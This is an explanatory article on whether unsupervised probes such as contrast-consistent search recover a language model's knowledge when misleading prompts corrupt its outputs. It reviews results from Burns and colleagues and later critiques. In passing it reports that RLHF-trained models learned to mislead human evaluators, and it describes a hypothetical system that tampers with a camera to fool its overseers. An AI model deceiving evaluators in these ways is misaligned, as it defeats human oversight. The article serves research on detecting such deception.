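# Whether unsupervised probes recover the truth when a language model's outputs are made misleading

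## Probes, contrast pairs and answers read from activations

A large language model answers a question by converting the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then converting those into a probability for each possible continuation. A researcher can also use a small classifier, called a probe, to read an answer directly from the activations, and this answer sometimes differs from the model's own. For example, a model that normally answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" may answer "no" when the question follows a few wrongly answered ones, while a probe on its activations still gives "yes". In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reported a result of this kind, measured over several thousand questions, for a probe trained without true or false labels. They presented it as a first step towards discovering what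 a language model knows as distinct from what it says.

Such a probe would be most useful for questions whose answers people cannot check. Burns and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training can lead a model to output falsehoods. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on raters' approval may produce errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues did not expect larger models alone to fix this, because the problem comes from what training rewards rather than from a lack of ability.

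Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, later measured the problem with raters. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The model had to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. Training against a reward built for this task made the model more convincing but barely more accurate. Evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time, since the passages ran to some 5,000 tokens.

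*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already named the gap between what a model represents and what people can see. It describes a security system that chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. If an action tampers with the camera, the picture looks fine, but the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, since it predicted the false picture correctly. One could train a second component to report such facts, but people can label only the situations they understand. In those situations, a component that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the camera, so correct labels cannot distinguish the two, and mistaken labels favour the one that imitates people.

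When hard questions lack reliable labels, one option is to train on easy questions that have them and hope that the result carries over. Another is to use no labels, which *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls unsupervised elicitation. *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), a companion essay to the 2022 paper, argues that a method that never uses human judgements has no obvious reason to start failing when questions go beyond human knowledge, so its success on questions that people can check is some evidence about questions that they cannot. Burns adds that the experiments do not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that the method can separate a model's beliefs from what a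 human would say.

### Activations and the model's own answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes these vectors to the next layer. Burns and colleagues used the last token's vector, by default from the last layer, though they found that the probe sometimes worked better with middle layers.

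Burns and colleagues used six models of three designs. An encoder computes activations for a whole text, while a decoder produces text token by token from what came before. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, GPT-J is a decoder, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine the two, so that normally the encoder takes in the question and the decoder produces the answer. For the combined models, they read activations from whichever half generally gave their probe the lower training loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. When they used the encoder, they gave it the question together with a proposed answer and left the decoder empty. If they had given it the question alone, its activations would have been the same whichever answer they proposed.

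Experimenters compare each probe with the model's own answers. To get a zero-shot answer, they give the model the question with no worked examples and take the candidate answer with the higher log probability, averaged over its tokens. Models often favour one of the two words whatever the question, and calibration corrects for this. If l₊ is the model's score for "yes" and l₋ is its score for "no", the uncalibrated answer is "yes" when l₊ > l₋, and the calibrated answer is "yes" when l₊ > l₋ + γ. The threshold γ is set so that half of all predictions are "yes". This correction suits the datasets used by Burns and colleagues, who had balanced the two labels, and it raised accuracy by about five points on average. RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer in this way without further training, so the experimenters first finetuned each model to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts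 another. They then used the difference between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction as the score.

### Probes and how to score them

A probe takes a model's activations as input and returns a score or a probability, without changing the model. Nearly all the work on this subject uses linear probes, which multiply each number in the activation vector by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the vector lies along that direction.

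Researchers train a supervised probe on examples labelled true or false, usually by logistic regression. Burns and colleagues treated this as a ceiling because it shows how much a linear reading of the activations can recover when the right answers are available for training. An unsupervised probe must find its direction from the activations alone, but Fry and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that its accuracy is still measured against the true labels.

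Accuracy is the share of questions that a method gets right, and guessing yields 50% on a balanced set of two-way questions. Accuracy depends on the threshold between "true" and "false" scores, while AUROC, the other common measure, does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is only 50%.

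### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features of a text to share this property with truth.

The method begins with contrast pairs. The experimenter takes a question with two mutually exclusive answers and writes it out twice, once with each answer attached. For example, both versions might ask whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, with one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". One version is therefore true and the other false, and the experimenter does not need to know which. The two versions are called the yes version, x⁺, and the no version, x⁻. The network processes each separately, producing two activation vectors, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

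These vectors differ in two obvious respects. They come from texts with different last words, and one text is true where the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, and the first is likely to be much the larger. To remove it, the experimenter averages the activations of all the yes versions in the dataset and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the no versions with their own average:

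φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Every yes version ends in the same word, so subtracting their average activation removes whatever that word adds equally to all of them. The differences among the yes versions remain, including the difference between true and false ones. The subtraction removes only the constant part of the word's effect, and a later review posted beneath Burns's essay points to evidence that some information about the answer word can survive it.

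Next comes the probe itself, a linear map followed by a sigmoid σ, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the vector of weights and b the constant. The output p(x) is meant to be the probability that the statement x is true, but at the start θ is random and the output means nothing. Training adjusts θ and b to make two quantities small, summed and averaged over all the pairs:

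consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe could minimise it alone by uselessly giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss penalises that solution because it is zero only when one member of the pair has probability zero. The confidence loss would also fail alone, since a probe could minimise it by giving zero to both members.

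Suppose the probe gives the yes version 0.9 and the no version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both versions would have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, for a total of 0.25. CCS estimates the probability of "yes" by averaging the yes version's probability and one minus the no version's. Here that is ½ × [0.9 + (1 − 0.2)] = 0.85, so CCS answers "yes".

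Reading the probe's output as an answer assumes that its "true" side really is the true side. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes the same pair's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, the confidence loss falls to 0.01, and the averaged probability of "yes" becomes 0.15. The reversed probe therefore gives the opposite answer, with a lower total loss on this pair. The difference arises because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a symmetric version that takes the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so both probes incur the same loss. With either version, training sorts the statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one.

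Burns and colleagues resolved this sign ambiguity when scoring, by computing the accuracy with each group in turn labelled "true" and keeping the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, follow the same rule, and Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC. The rule uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that CCS can never score below 50% on a test set, whereas zero-shot answers can. Burns and colleagues also described a way to do without labels in principle, though they did not use it for their reported accuracies. If two statements land in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever group that statement lands in is the false one.

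The loss has many local minima, so the result of training can depend on the random starting values. Burns and colleagues therefore trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels. Schouten and Bloem tested the effect of the starting values by training CCS thirty times per dataset on the middle layer of Llama-2-7b. On simple statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with almost no spread. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points when they took the activations from the answer token.

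### The principal-component variant

A simpler method uses the same contrast pairs but drops both losses. For each pair, it subtracts one normalised vector from the other, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). If the two texts differ only in their truth, these differences should vary mainly along a direction related to truth. The method uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component. It then projects each difference onto that direction and sorts the questions by whether the result is above or below zero. It needs no random start and has the same sign ambiguity as CCS.

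The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the positions of the two normalised vectors along some direction. Both have mean zero, so the variance of their difference is

mean of (s⁺)² + mean of (s⁻)² − 2 × mean of (s⁺ × s⁻)

The confidence loss pushes positions away from zero, which increases the first two terms, and the consistency loss pushes the members of a pair to opposite sides, which increases the last. Schouten and Bloem's experiments led to a related conclusion, that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a great deal. On the IMDB film reviews, the accuracy of CCS fell from 87% with both losses to 81% with the confidence loss alone and 60% with the consistency loss alone. These results fit the view of Farquhar and colleagues, who credit much of the performance of CCS to the contrast pairs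 and standard unsupervised learning, and doubt that the consistency loss is very important.

The methods can still differ in accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found the top principal component about as accurate as CCS on most of the simpler datasets when they used activations from the answer token. Its accuracy dropped to 51% on the statements about cities when they used activations from the full stop after the answer, while CCS reached 98%.

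### Accuracy on clean prompts

Burns and colleagues tested all this on ten datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each and about nine wordings of the question per dataset. They trained each probe on 60% of the examples and tested it on the rest. In most of the datasets, the task is to identify the sentiment of a review, the topic of an article or the likelier ending of a story, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In these tasks, "true" means that the version of the text carries the right label. Few of the datasets contain questions about facts of the world, such as "Are cats mammals?" The table gives percentage accuracies on clean prompts, which have nothing added to push the model towards a wrong answer.

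| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated zero-shot answers. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1. These average accuracies exclude T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. T0's calibrated zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, against 77.6% for CCS.

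CCS's four-point average lead comes mostly from T5, where it leads by almost thirteen points. Across the other four models, the lead averages just under two. CCS trails the supervised probe by a larger and more consistent margin. The probe's 83.7% accuracy shows that the activations contain considerable information about the right answers that CCS fails to find, especially in RoBERTa and GPT-J, where CCS is only about twelve points better than guessing.

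A probe could reach such figures by picking up a quirk of each dataset, such as which of the two answer words tends to be correct. Burns and colleagues checked this by training on one dataset and testing on the others. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% after transfer, slightly above the figure for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so the direction CCS finds there is not specific to product reviews.

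UnifiedQA is the model in which false answers placed before the question lowered zero-shot accuracy, while the CCS probe's accuracy held up. On clean prompts, the model's calibrated zero-shot answers were right 80.4% of the time and the CCS probe's 82.1%.

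## The original test: wrong answers placed before the question

Language models learn to continue text whether or not it is correct, so a model that has read several false answers should be more likely to produce another. Burns and colleagues tried to use this tendency to separate a model's outputs from its knowledge. If false text makes the outputs less accurate but leaves the model's internal assessment of a question intact, zero-shot accuracy should fall, while a probe that reads that assessment should remain as accurate as before. They called the experiment an initial proof of concept.

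### The added text

The text they added, called a prefix, is a list of seven short questions with answers. According to the list, life expectancy in the United States is ten years, the president in 1955 was Abraham Lincoln, Lincoln belonged to the Social Democratic Party of Germany, telescopes work using beams that the eye emits, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The other two questions are nonsense, and the answers given are that the square root of banana is 42 and a bonk contains three squigs.

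Burns and colleagues placed the same list before every question. They used the same six models, ten datasets and wordings as in the clean test. For example, a prompt built from the IMDB film reviews contained the seven questions and answers, then a review, then a question about whether the review was positive or negative. For the probes, they put the list at the start of both members of each contrast pair.

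The seven examples in the prefix have little in common with the test questions that follow. Their answers are numbers, names and phrases, while each test question offers a choice between two labels or sentences. No example involves judging a review, sorting a news article or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model that imitated the prefix closely would therefore have some reason to answer absurdly, but no example of choosing the wrong one of two options.

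### Results for the six models

The table gives percentage accuracies without the prefix and then with it. The zero-shot answers are calibrated, and the average again leaves out T0.

| Model | Zero-shot answers | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 77.0 → 77.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
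| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 60.8 → 61.1 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 68.3 → 69.4 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 78.8 → 76.7 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 70.1 → 70.0 | 83.7 → 84.3 |

UnifiedQA, a version of T5 finetuned to answer questions, is the only model whose answers became much worse. Its zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points while CCS accuracy rose by 1.7, so CCS's lead over zero-shot grew from 1.7 points to 12.9.

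Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Burns and colleagues calculated that, with about 3,800 test examples, the standard error of such an average is at most about 0.8 points. The 1.7-point rise in CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA is only about twice that, and the accuracy on clean prompts also has sampling error, so it is safer to treat CCS accuracy there as unchanged.

This calculation concerns the choice of questions and cannot show whether the result would hold for other models. Among the other five models, the largest fall in zero-shot accuracy was 2.8 points, for T5, whose accuracy was not far above chance without the prefix. GPT-J's accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Averaged across RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J and T5, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 0.2 points with the prefix, and CCS accuracy fell by about half a point.

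DeBERTa does not fit the general claim. The prefix lowered its zero-shot accuracy by 0.8 points and the accuracy of CCS by 3.1, which eliminated the lead CCS had on clean prompts. On T0 the two drops were about equal, at 2.3 points for zero-shot accuracy and 2.6 for CCS.

Burns and colleagues wrote in their main text that most of the models were robust to the prefix. Their abstract is less specific and could be read as saying that CCS had stayed accurate across several misled models. An early critique on the forum LessWrong pointed out the difference and offered two interpretations. Either CCS avoids a failure that rarely happens, or nobody knows whether CCS is robust, because the prefix did not mislead five of the six models. For those five, the second interpretation seems right, because testing a probe on a model that still answers as well as before doesn't show whether the probe can withstand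 misleading outputs.

The exception, UnifiedQA, is also the model on which CCS works best. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, re-ran parts of the original study on clean prompts with the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He advised researchers who want clean results to use CCS on UnifiedQA and avoid GPT models. GPT-J is the only one of the six models that is decoder-only, like most large language models today, and the prefix improved its answers. The experiment therefore includes no misled model of the kind people would now most want to probe.

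### Misled or distracted

Even for UnifiedQA, it is unclear whether the prefix lowered accuracy because its answers were false. Burns and colleagues also tried the prefix with correct answers and found that the models behaved in a qualitatively similar way. They reported this in a footnote and an appendix, without figures, and noted that it agreed with earlier research in which wrong labels on worked examples often did little to reduce a model's accuracy. They wrote that the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training text.

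If that explanation is right, the experiment tests whether a probe resists interference from irrelevant text. Such text can disrupt a model's answers without making the model imitate falsehood, just as a long and confusing preamble might. A probe that resists this interference could still be useful, and it would still show that the activations hold information missing from the outputs. But it would not show that the model represents the truth while imitating false text, which is the situation the experiment was meant to create.

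Burns and colleagues listed the hundred tokens with the highest average probability in UnifiedQA's outputs on the IMDB reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first, and synonyms such as "Neg" also ranked high. With the prefix, the two labels stayed in the top hundred but lost probability relative to other tokens, and their synonyms dropped out. Many of the new top tokens were numbers. Since several answers in the prefix contain numbers, Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence that the model was producing false text by imitating its context.

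The numerical replies suggest that the model was imitating the form of the answers in the prefix. "42" is an irrelevant reply to a question about a film review, and a model could also learn to give it from a list of correct numerical answers. A prefix of correct answers would presumably still have included a number for life expectancy.

The shift towards numbers also doesn't explain the fall in accuracy by itself, because the zero-shot method only compares the scores of the two labels. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.3 for a review, and the prefix reduces these to 0.02 and 0.01. The model would now almost certainly write something else if left to generate text, but its zero-shot answer is still "positive". Because of calibration, a prefix that pushed every review equally towards "negative" wouldn't change accuracy either.

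Accuracy fell by 9.5 points, so the prefix must have changed which reviews, articles and sentences the model scored as more positive or more likely than others. The model could have been imitating the wrong answers, or the prefix could have added noise. A model that systematically gives the wrong label in place of the right one should score below 50%. UnifiedQA still averaged 70.9%, which is compatible with partial imitation but looks more like noise.

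### Encoder and decoder activations

The CCS figures for UnifiedQA in the table come from its encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder's activations instead, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%. This 7.5-point drop is close to the 9.5-point drop for the model's zero-shot answers. With the prefix, CCS on the decoder was only 2.6 points more accurate than the zero-shot answers, compared with 12.9 points for CCS on the encoder.

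They had chosen the encoder because its training loss was lower. They took the difference as a sign that activations further from the output are more robust and less closely tied to the model's answers, and that CCS can take advantage of this. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS also worked better on the middle layers than on the last ones, even without a prefix.

The source of the activations complicates this interpretation. When CCS was trained on the encoder, the encoder received both the question and the proposed answer, whereas in zero-shot answering the decoder scores the proposed answer. The accurate probe therefore used activations from a different computation than the one that produced the model's wrong answers. When CCS was trained on the decoder, the encoder received the question and the decoder received the proposed answer, much as in zero-shot answering. This setup more closely tests whether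 a probe can find the right answer while the model is giving a wrong one, and in it CCS lost most of its resistance to the wrong answers placed before the question.

The robustness also seems to come more from the encoder's activations than from CCS. The supervised probe stayed at about 90% on UnifiedQA, so those activations still contained the information a linear probe with labels needed. The top principal component lost only 2.1 points. No supervised result with the prefix has been published for the decoder, so we can't tell whether its activations no longer contained the right answers in a linear form, or whether they still did and CCS found something else.

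A fair comparison would also read the model's own answers from an earlier layer, as the probe does. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) added such baselines, called early exits, to the original CCS experiments. An early exit takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer and skips the layers after it, so it can show how much of a probe's advantage comes from reading an earlier layer.

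Another test, which used no misleading text, gave Burns and colleagues further evidence that CCS does more than copy a model's outputs. They used a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in hidden words. When no word is hidden, its most likely output at each position is the word already there, which is little evidence of whether a statement is true. They also moved the label to the middle of the prompt, before an Amazon review, and read the activations at the end. CCS identified the sentiment correctly in 93.7% of cases, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the model's outputs at the same position. This supports the claim that activations can be more informative than outputs, but the outputs in this test were uninformative by design, and nothing had pushed them towards a false answer.

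### How many questions separate the probe from the output

A probe that detects what the model knows and a probe that copies the model's answer agree whenever that answer is right. UnifiedQA still answered 70.9% of questions correctly with the prefix, so those questions cannot distinguish the two probes. The most informative questions are the ones the model answered correctly without the prefix and wrongly with it. Accuracy fell by a net 9.5 points, so there were about 360 such questions among the 3,800 in the test, or somewhat more if the prefix also corrected some errors.

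On the published averages, CCS was right on 83.8% of questions and the model on 70.9%, so CCS must have been right and the model wrong on at least 12.9% of all questions. Those make up at least 44% of the model's wrong answers, so CCS cannot have been merely repeating the model's final answer.

The averages don't show how CCS did on the questions that the prefix turned from right to wrong. These made up a net 9.5% of all questions, and CCS was wrong on 16.2%, so it could in principle have failed on all of them and outperformed the model only on questions that the model already got wrong without the prefix. This is unlikely, because the accuracy of CCS did not fall. But the claim that a probe recovers what the model knew before it was misled is about these questions, and counting CCS's right and wrong answers on them would test it directly.

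CCS is scored in whichever orientation gives the higher accuracy, so a probe that copies the model's wrong answers can still score well. If a prompt made the model answer 84% of questions wrongly, its zero-shot accuracy would be 16%, but a probe that copied those answers would score 84%. The scoring rule cannot explain much of the gap on UnifiedQA, whose accuracy stayed well above 50% on average, but it would hide a complete failure of the probe under a more effective prompt.

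The same rule raises the baseline accuracy. Roger tested untrained linear probes with random weights, choosing the better orientation for each, and found that their accuracy was often very high. Trained CCS probes did better, though not by a huge margin. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, where the right answers are presumably easy to find in the activations. Burns and colleagues' table has no random-probe baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 83.8% accuracy with the prefix depends on CCS finding a particular direction.

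### Which prompts the probe was trained on

The meaning of the result depends on whether Burns and colleagues trained the probe on clean or misleading prompts. If they trained it on clean prompts and tested it with the prefix, the direction that separates right from wrong answers must have stayed much the same when the outputs got worse. If they trained it on prompts with the prefix, CCS found such a direction in activations that the prefix had already affected. The second case is closer to that of a model whose outputs are always unreliable, since nobody has clean examples from such a model.

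Their description suggests the second case, but they never stated explicitly which prompts they used to train the probe in the table. By default, they trained CCS on the training part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and they specified no other procedure for this experiment. They also wrote that they added either the prefix or an empty string to each prompt before computing the activations from which CCS learns.

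If the training prompts did contain the prefix, the method had some protection against it. Every text began with the same seven questions and answers, so CCS would have removed any effect the prefix had equally on all the activations when it subtracted the averages. Only effects that varied from question to question could have disturbed the probe. The effects of a prefix that changed with each question, or that argued for a particular answer, would be harder to remove this way.

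*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists errors in the code released with the study. The code computed the averages before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test examples contributed to the averages subtracted from them. The list calls this bad practice that could cause overfitting. It also reports that the code scaled the activations differently from the published description. Neither point shows that the UnifiedQA result is wrong. Roger used a modified version of the code and still found CCS about 92% accurate on UnifiedQA, on clean prompts and on the datasets he had selected as easy for the model.

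### Correct labels and latent knowledge

According to the early critique, accuracy against a dataset's labels measures latent knowledge only if one assumes that the model knows the right answer to every question. If CCS gives a wrong answer, the probe may have missed what the model knows, or the model may not know the answer. Even if CCS gives the right answer, this shows only that the activations contain enough information to choose the right label, and the model may not believe the answer.

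Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS can work only if the model is able to judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it, and that it is not clear when these conditions hold. The supervised probe reached 90.1% on UnifiedQA with the prefix, so a linear probe trained with labels could have correctly answered at least some of the questions that CCS got wrong.

The content of the questions also limits the conclusion. In the sentiment datasets, the right answer depends only on the review, so false claims about telescopes and the Olympics have no bearing on it. If accuracy holds up despite the prefix, the encoder still represents whether a label fits the text beside it. A harder test would ask about facts that the false context directly contradicts, because the model would have to represent both what the context claims and what is true.

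Roger's results also make it harder to argue that the CCS direction is where UnifiedQA stores its knowledge. He trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The second direction was still about 91% accurate, and accuracy declined only slightly over twenty directions. He also found that, on questions outside the training data, CCS probes often classified both members of a contrast pair as true, or both as false. Their answers were accurate because the probability for the right member tended to be more extreme. High accuracy with a prefix is therefore compatible with many different readings of the activations, most of which do not behave like a consistent set of beliefs.

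### Later assessments

In a later review beneath Burns's essay, the reviewer supported the research direction and credited the study with showing that simple methods could make progress on the problem. He accepted that CCS can work in some cases where a prompt is misleading, but with hindsight he considered the results somewhat overstated. He did not find CCS in its original form especially promising for eliciting knowledge, mainly because it does not reliably find a robust direction for truth and the contrast pairs seem to account for most of its accuracy.

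Comparing CCS with direct questions also gives different results on newer models. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) tested whether CCS could identify true statements using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a decoder model trained to follow instructions. They did not try to mislead the model. They compared CCS with asking the model directly and with a supervised probe on the activations of the statements. The table gives average percentage accuracies on their three collections of statements.

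| Collection | Asking the model | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (short factual statements) | 85.4 | 63.2 | 89.7 |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's replies to hard questions) | 63.7 | 56.9 | 73.3 |
| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia articles) | 60.2 | 56.8 | 73.6 |

CCS did worse than the direct question on all three collections. It did better on two of their eighteen subsets, by less than a point each. The supervised probe beat the direct question on every collection, so the activations again contained information that CCS did not use.

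Part of the shortfall may come from how Srey and colleagues applied the method. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers with CCS instead of the usual linear probe, and it reached only 51.7% on statements about cities. Schouten and Bloem reached 99% on statements about cities with a linear probe on a middle layer of an older Llama model. The two sets of statements were not necessarily comparable, but such a large difference suggests that CCS is sensitive to how it is applied.

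On the models of 2022, CCS was slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers even on clean prompts, so users had some reason to prefer it. With a model that does as well on short factual statements as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CCS would be worth using only if it beat the model's own answers on prompts that make those answers much worse.

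## Prompts that push the model's answers further from the truth

Burns and colleagues used absurd questions and answers, which substantially lowered the accuracy of only one model, and that model still answered most questions correctly. A stronger test needs prompts that make most of a model's answers wrong. Nandi and colleagues (2023) looked for such prompts and measured their effect on CCS in *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*. They did the work in AI Safety Hub Labs, a research programme, and published it on LessWrong.

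### Four additions to the question

Nandi and colleagues left each original question intact and added one sentence to it.

| Prompt | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Ask Prefix | What is the incorrect answer? *Question* |
| Ask Suffix | *Question* What is the incorrect answer? |
| Incorrect Prefix | One of the following choices is "*wrong answer*" *Question* |
| Correct Prefix | One of the following choices is "*right answer*" *Question* |

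The two Ask prompts add the same words to every question, while the Incorrect Prefix and Correct Prefix add words that depend on the question's label. For a favourable film review, for example, the Incorrect Prefix includes the answer "negative" and the Correct Prefix includes "positive".

They used the ten datasets of the 2022 study and five of its six models, again leaving out T0. They calculated accuracy for each dataset and then took the mean.

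Each CCS probe was trained on clean prompts and tested on altered ones, so the fitting data is clear, unlike in the 2022 experiment. Training on clean prompts is essential when the altered prompts mention an answer. With the Incorrect Prefix, the right answer is always the one the added sentence leaves out, so a probe trained on such prompts could score perfectly by picking the unmentioned answer, without using any information about the review or article.

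Nandi and colleagues compared CCS with a supervised probe trained on the same clean prompts. If both probes fail on an altered prompt, the cause is probably not specific to CCS. The researchers also averaged the accuracy of 100 probes with random weights to show how well an arbitrary direction does.

All accuracies are measured against the original labels, even when the prompt asks for the incorrect answer. Some of the probes' accuracies fell far below 50%, so Nandi and colleagues must have kept the orientation that worked on clean prompts instead of choosing the better one for each altered prompt.

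### The best and worst cases

The most favourable result for CCS came from UnifiedQA with the Ask Prefix. The model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS's accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. The other two misleading prompts also reduced the model's accuracy to 55% or less, and CCS's accuracy stayed at 67% or above with all three prompts.

This result shows that, with the Ask Prefix, CCS was right on most of the questions where the added text changed UnifiedQA's answer from right to wrong, which the 2022 averages did not show. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 58 points, so its answers changed from right to wrong on at least 58% of the questions. CCS was wrong on 20% of all questions. Even if all of its errors were on the questions where UnifiedQA's answer became wrong, CCS would still have been right on at least 38 of every 58 of them, or about two thirds.

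Accuracy was lowest with DeBERTa when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer first, falling below 31% for every method, including the supervised probe. A direction that separated right from wrong answers on clean prompts mostly picked wrong answers on these prompts. The activations still contained information about the right answer, since reversing such a probe would make it more than 69% accurate, but without labels, nobody would know to reverse it.

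The remaining results lie between these two. The Incorrect Prefix and the Correct Prefix affected all the models that Nandi and colleagues analysed. The Ask Suffix affected all of them except T5, and the Ask Prefix affected only UnifiedQA and T5. Each model had at least one prompt that lowered its zero-shot accuracy by more than 25 points, to below 50%. Prompts that made the model's answers less accurate generally made CCS and the supervised probe less accurate too, but by a smaller amount. The trained probes tended to stay above chance, and the supervised probe did better than CCS.

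Nandi and colleagues excluded GPT-J from their analysis because its zero-shot accuracy hardly changed on altered prompts. It was only 52.4% on clean prompts, close enough to guessing that it had little room to fall. GPT-J was again the only decoder-only model, so the follow-up did not fill the gap in the 2022 evidence about such models.

CCS was most stable on T5 and its finetuned version, UnifiedQA. Nandi and colleagues suggested that T5 may represent truth along a more prominent linear direction than the other models. But if the follow-up used encoder activations from T5 and UnifiedQA, as the 2022 study did, these were also the only two models where the probe and the answer came from different parts of the network, which could explain the stability instead. In RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both come from the same encoder. Separate results for encoder and decoder activations could have distinguished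 the two explanations, but Nandi and colleagues did not report them.

### Disagreement as a sign of falsehood

If a probe stays accurate when a model's answers do not, disagreement between the two could indicate that the model's answer is false. Nandi and colleagues tested this by measuring how often CCS and the model disagreed, and how often CCS was right when they did. With the Ask Prefix, CCS and UnifiedQA disagreed on 70% of questions, and CCS was right in 86% of those cases.

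Each question has two possible answers, so when the probe and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Only CCS was right on 0.70 × 0.86, or about 60%, of all questions, and only the model was right on 0.70 × 0.14, or about 10%. They agreed on the remaining 30%, so there they were either both right or both wrong. If both were right on about 18% of all questions, CCS was right on 60 + 18 = 78% overall and the model on 10 + 18 = 28%, close to the reported 80% and 27%.

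The match is not exact, probably because Nandi and colleagues averaged over ten datasets. Each dataset's percentage is calculated on a different number of disagreements, so the mean need not equal the percentage for all the disagreements pooled. The overall accuracies and the disagreement rate don't have this problem, and together they determine how the questions divide up. The table gives the resulting percentages of all questions for UnifiedQA.

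| | Clean prompt | Ask Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 71 | 18.5 |
| Only CCS right | 10 | 61.5 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 8.5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 11.5 |

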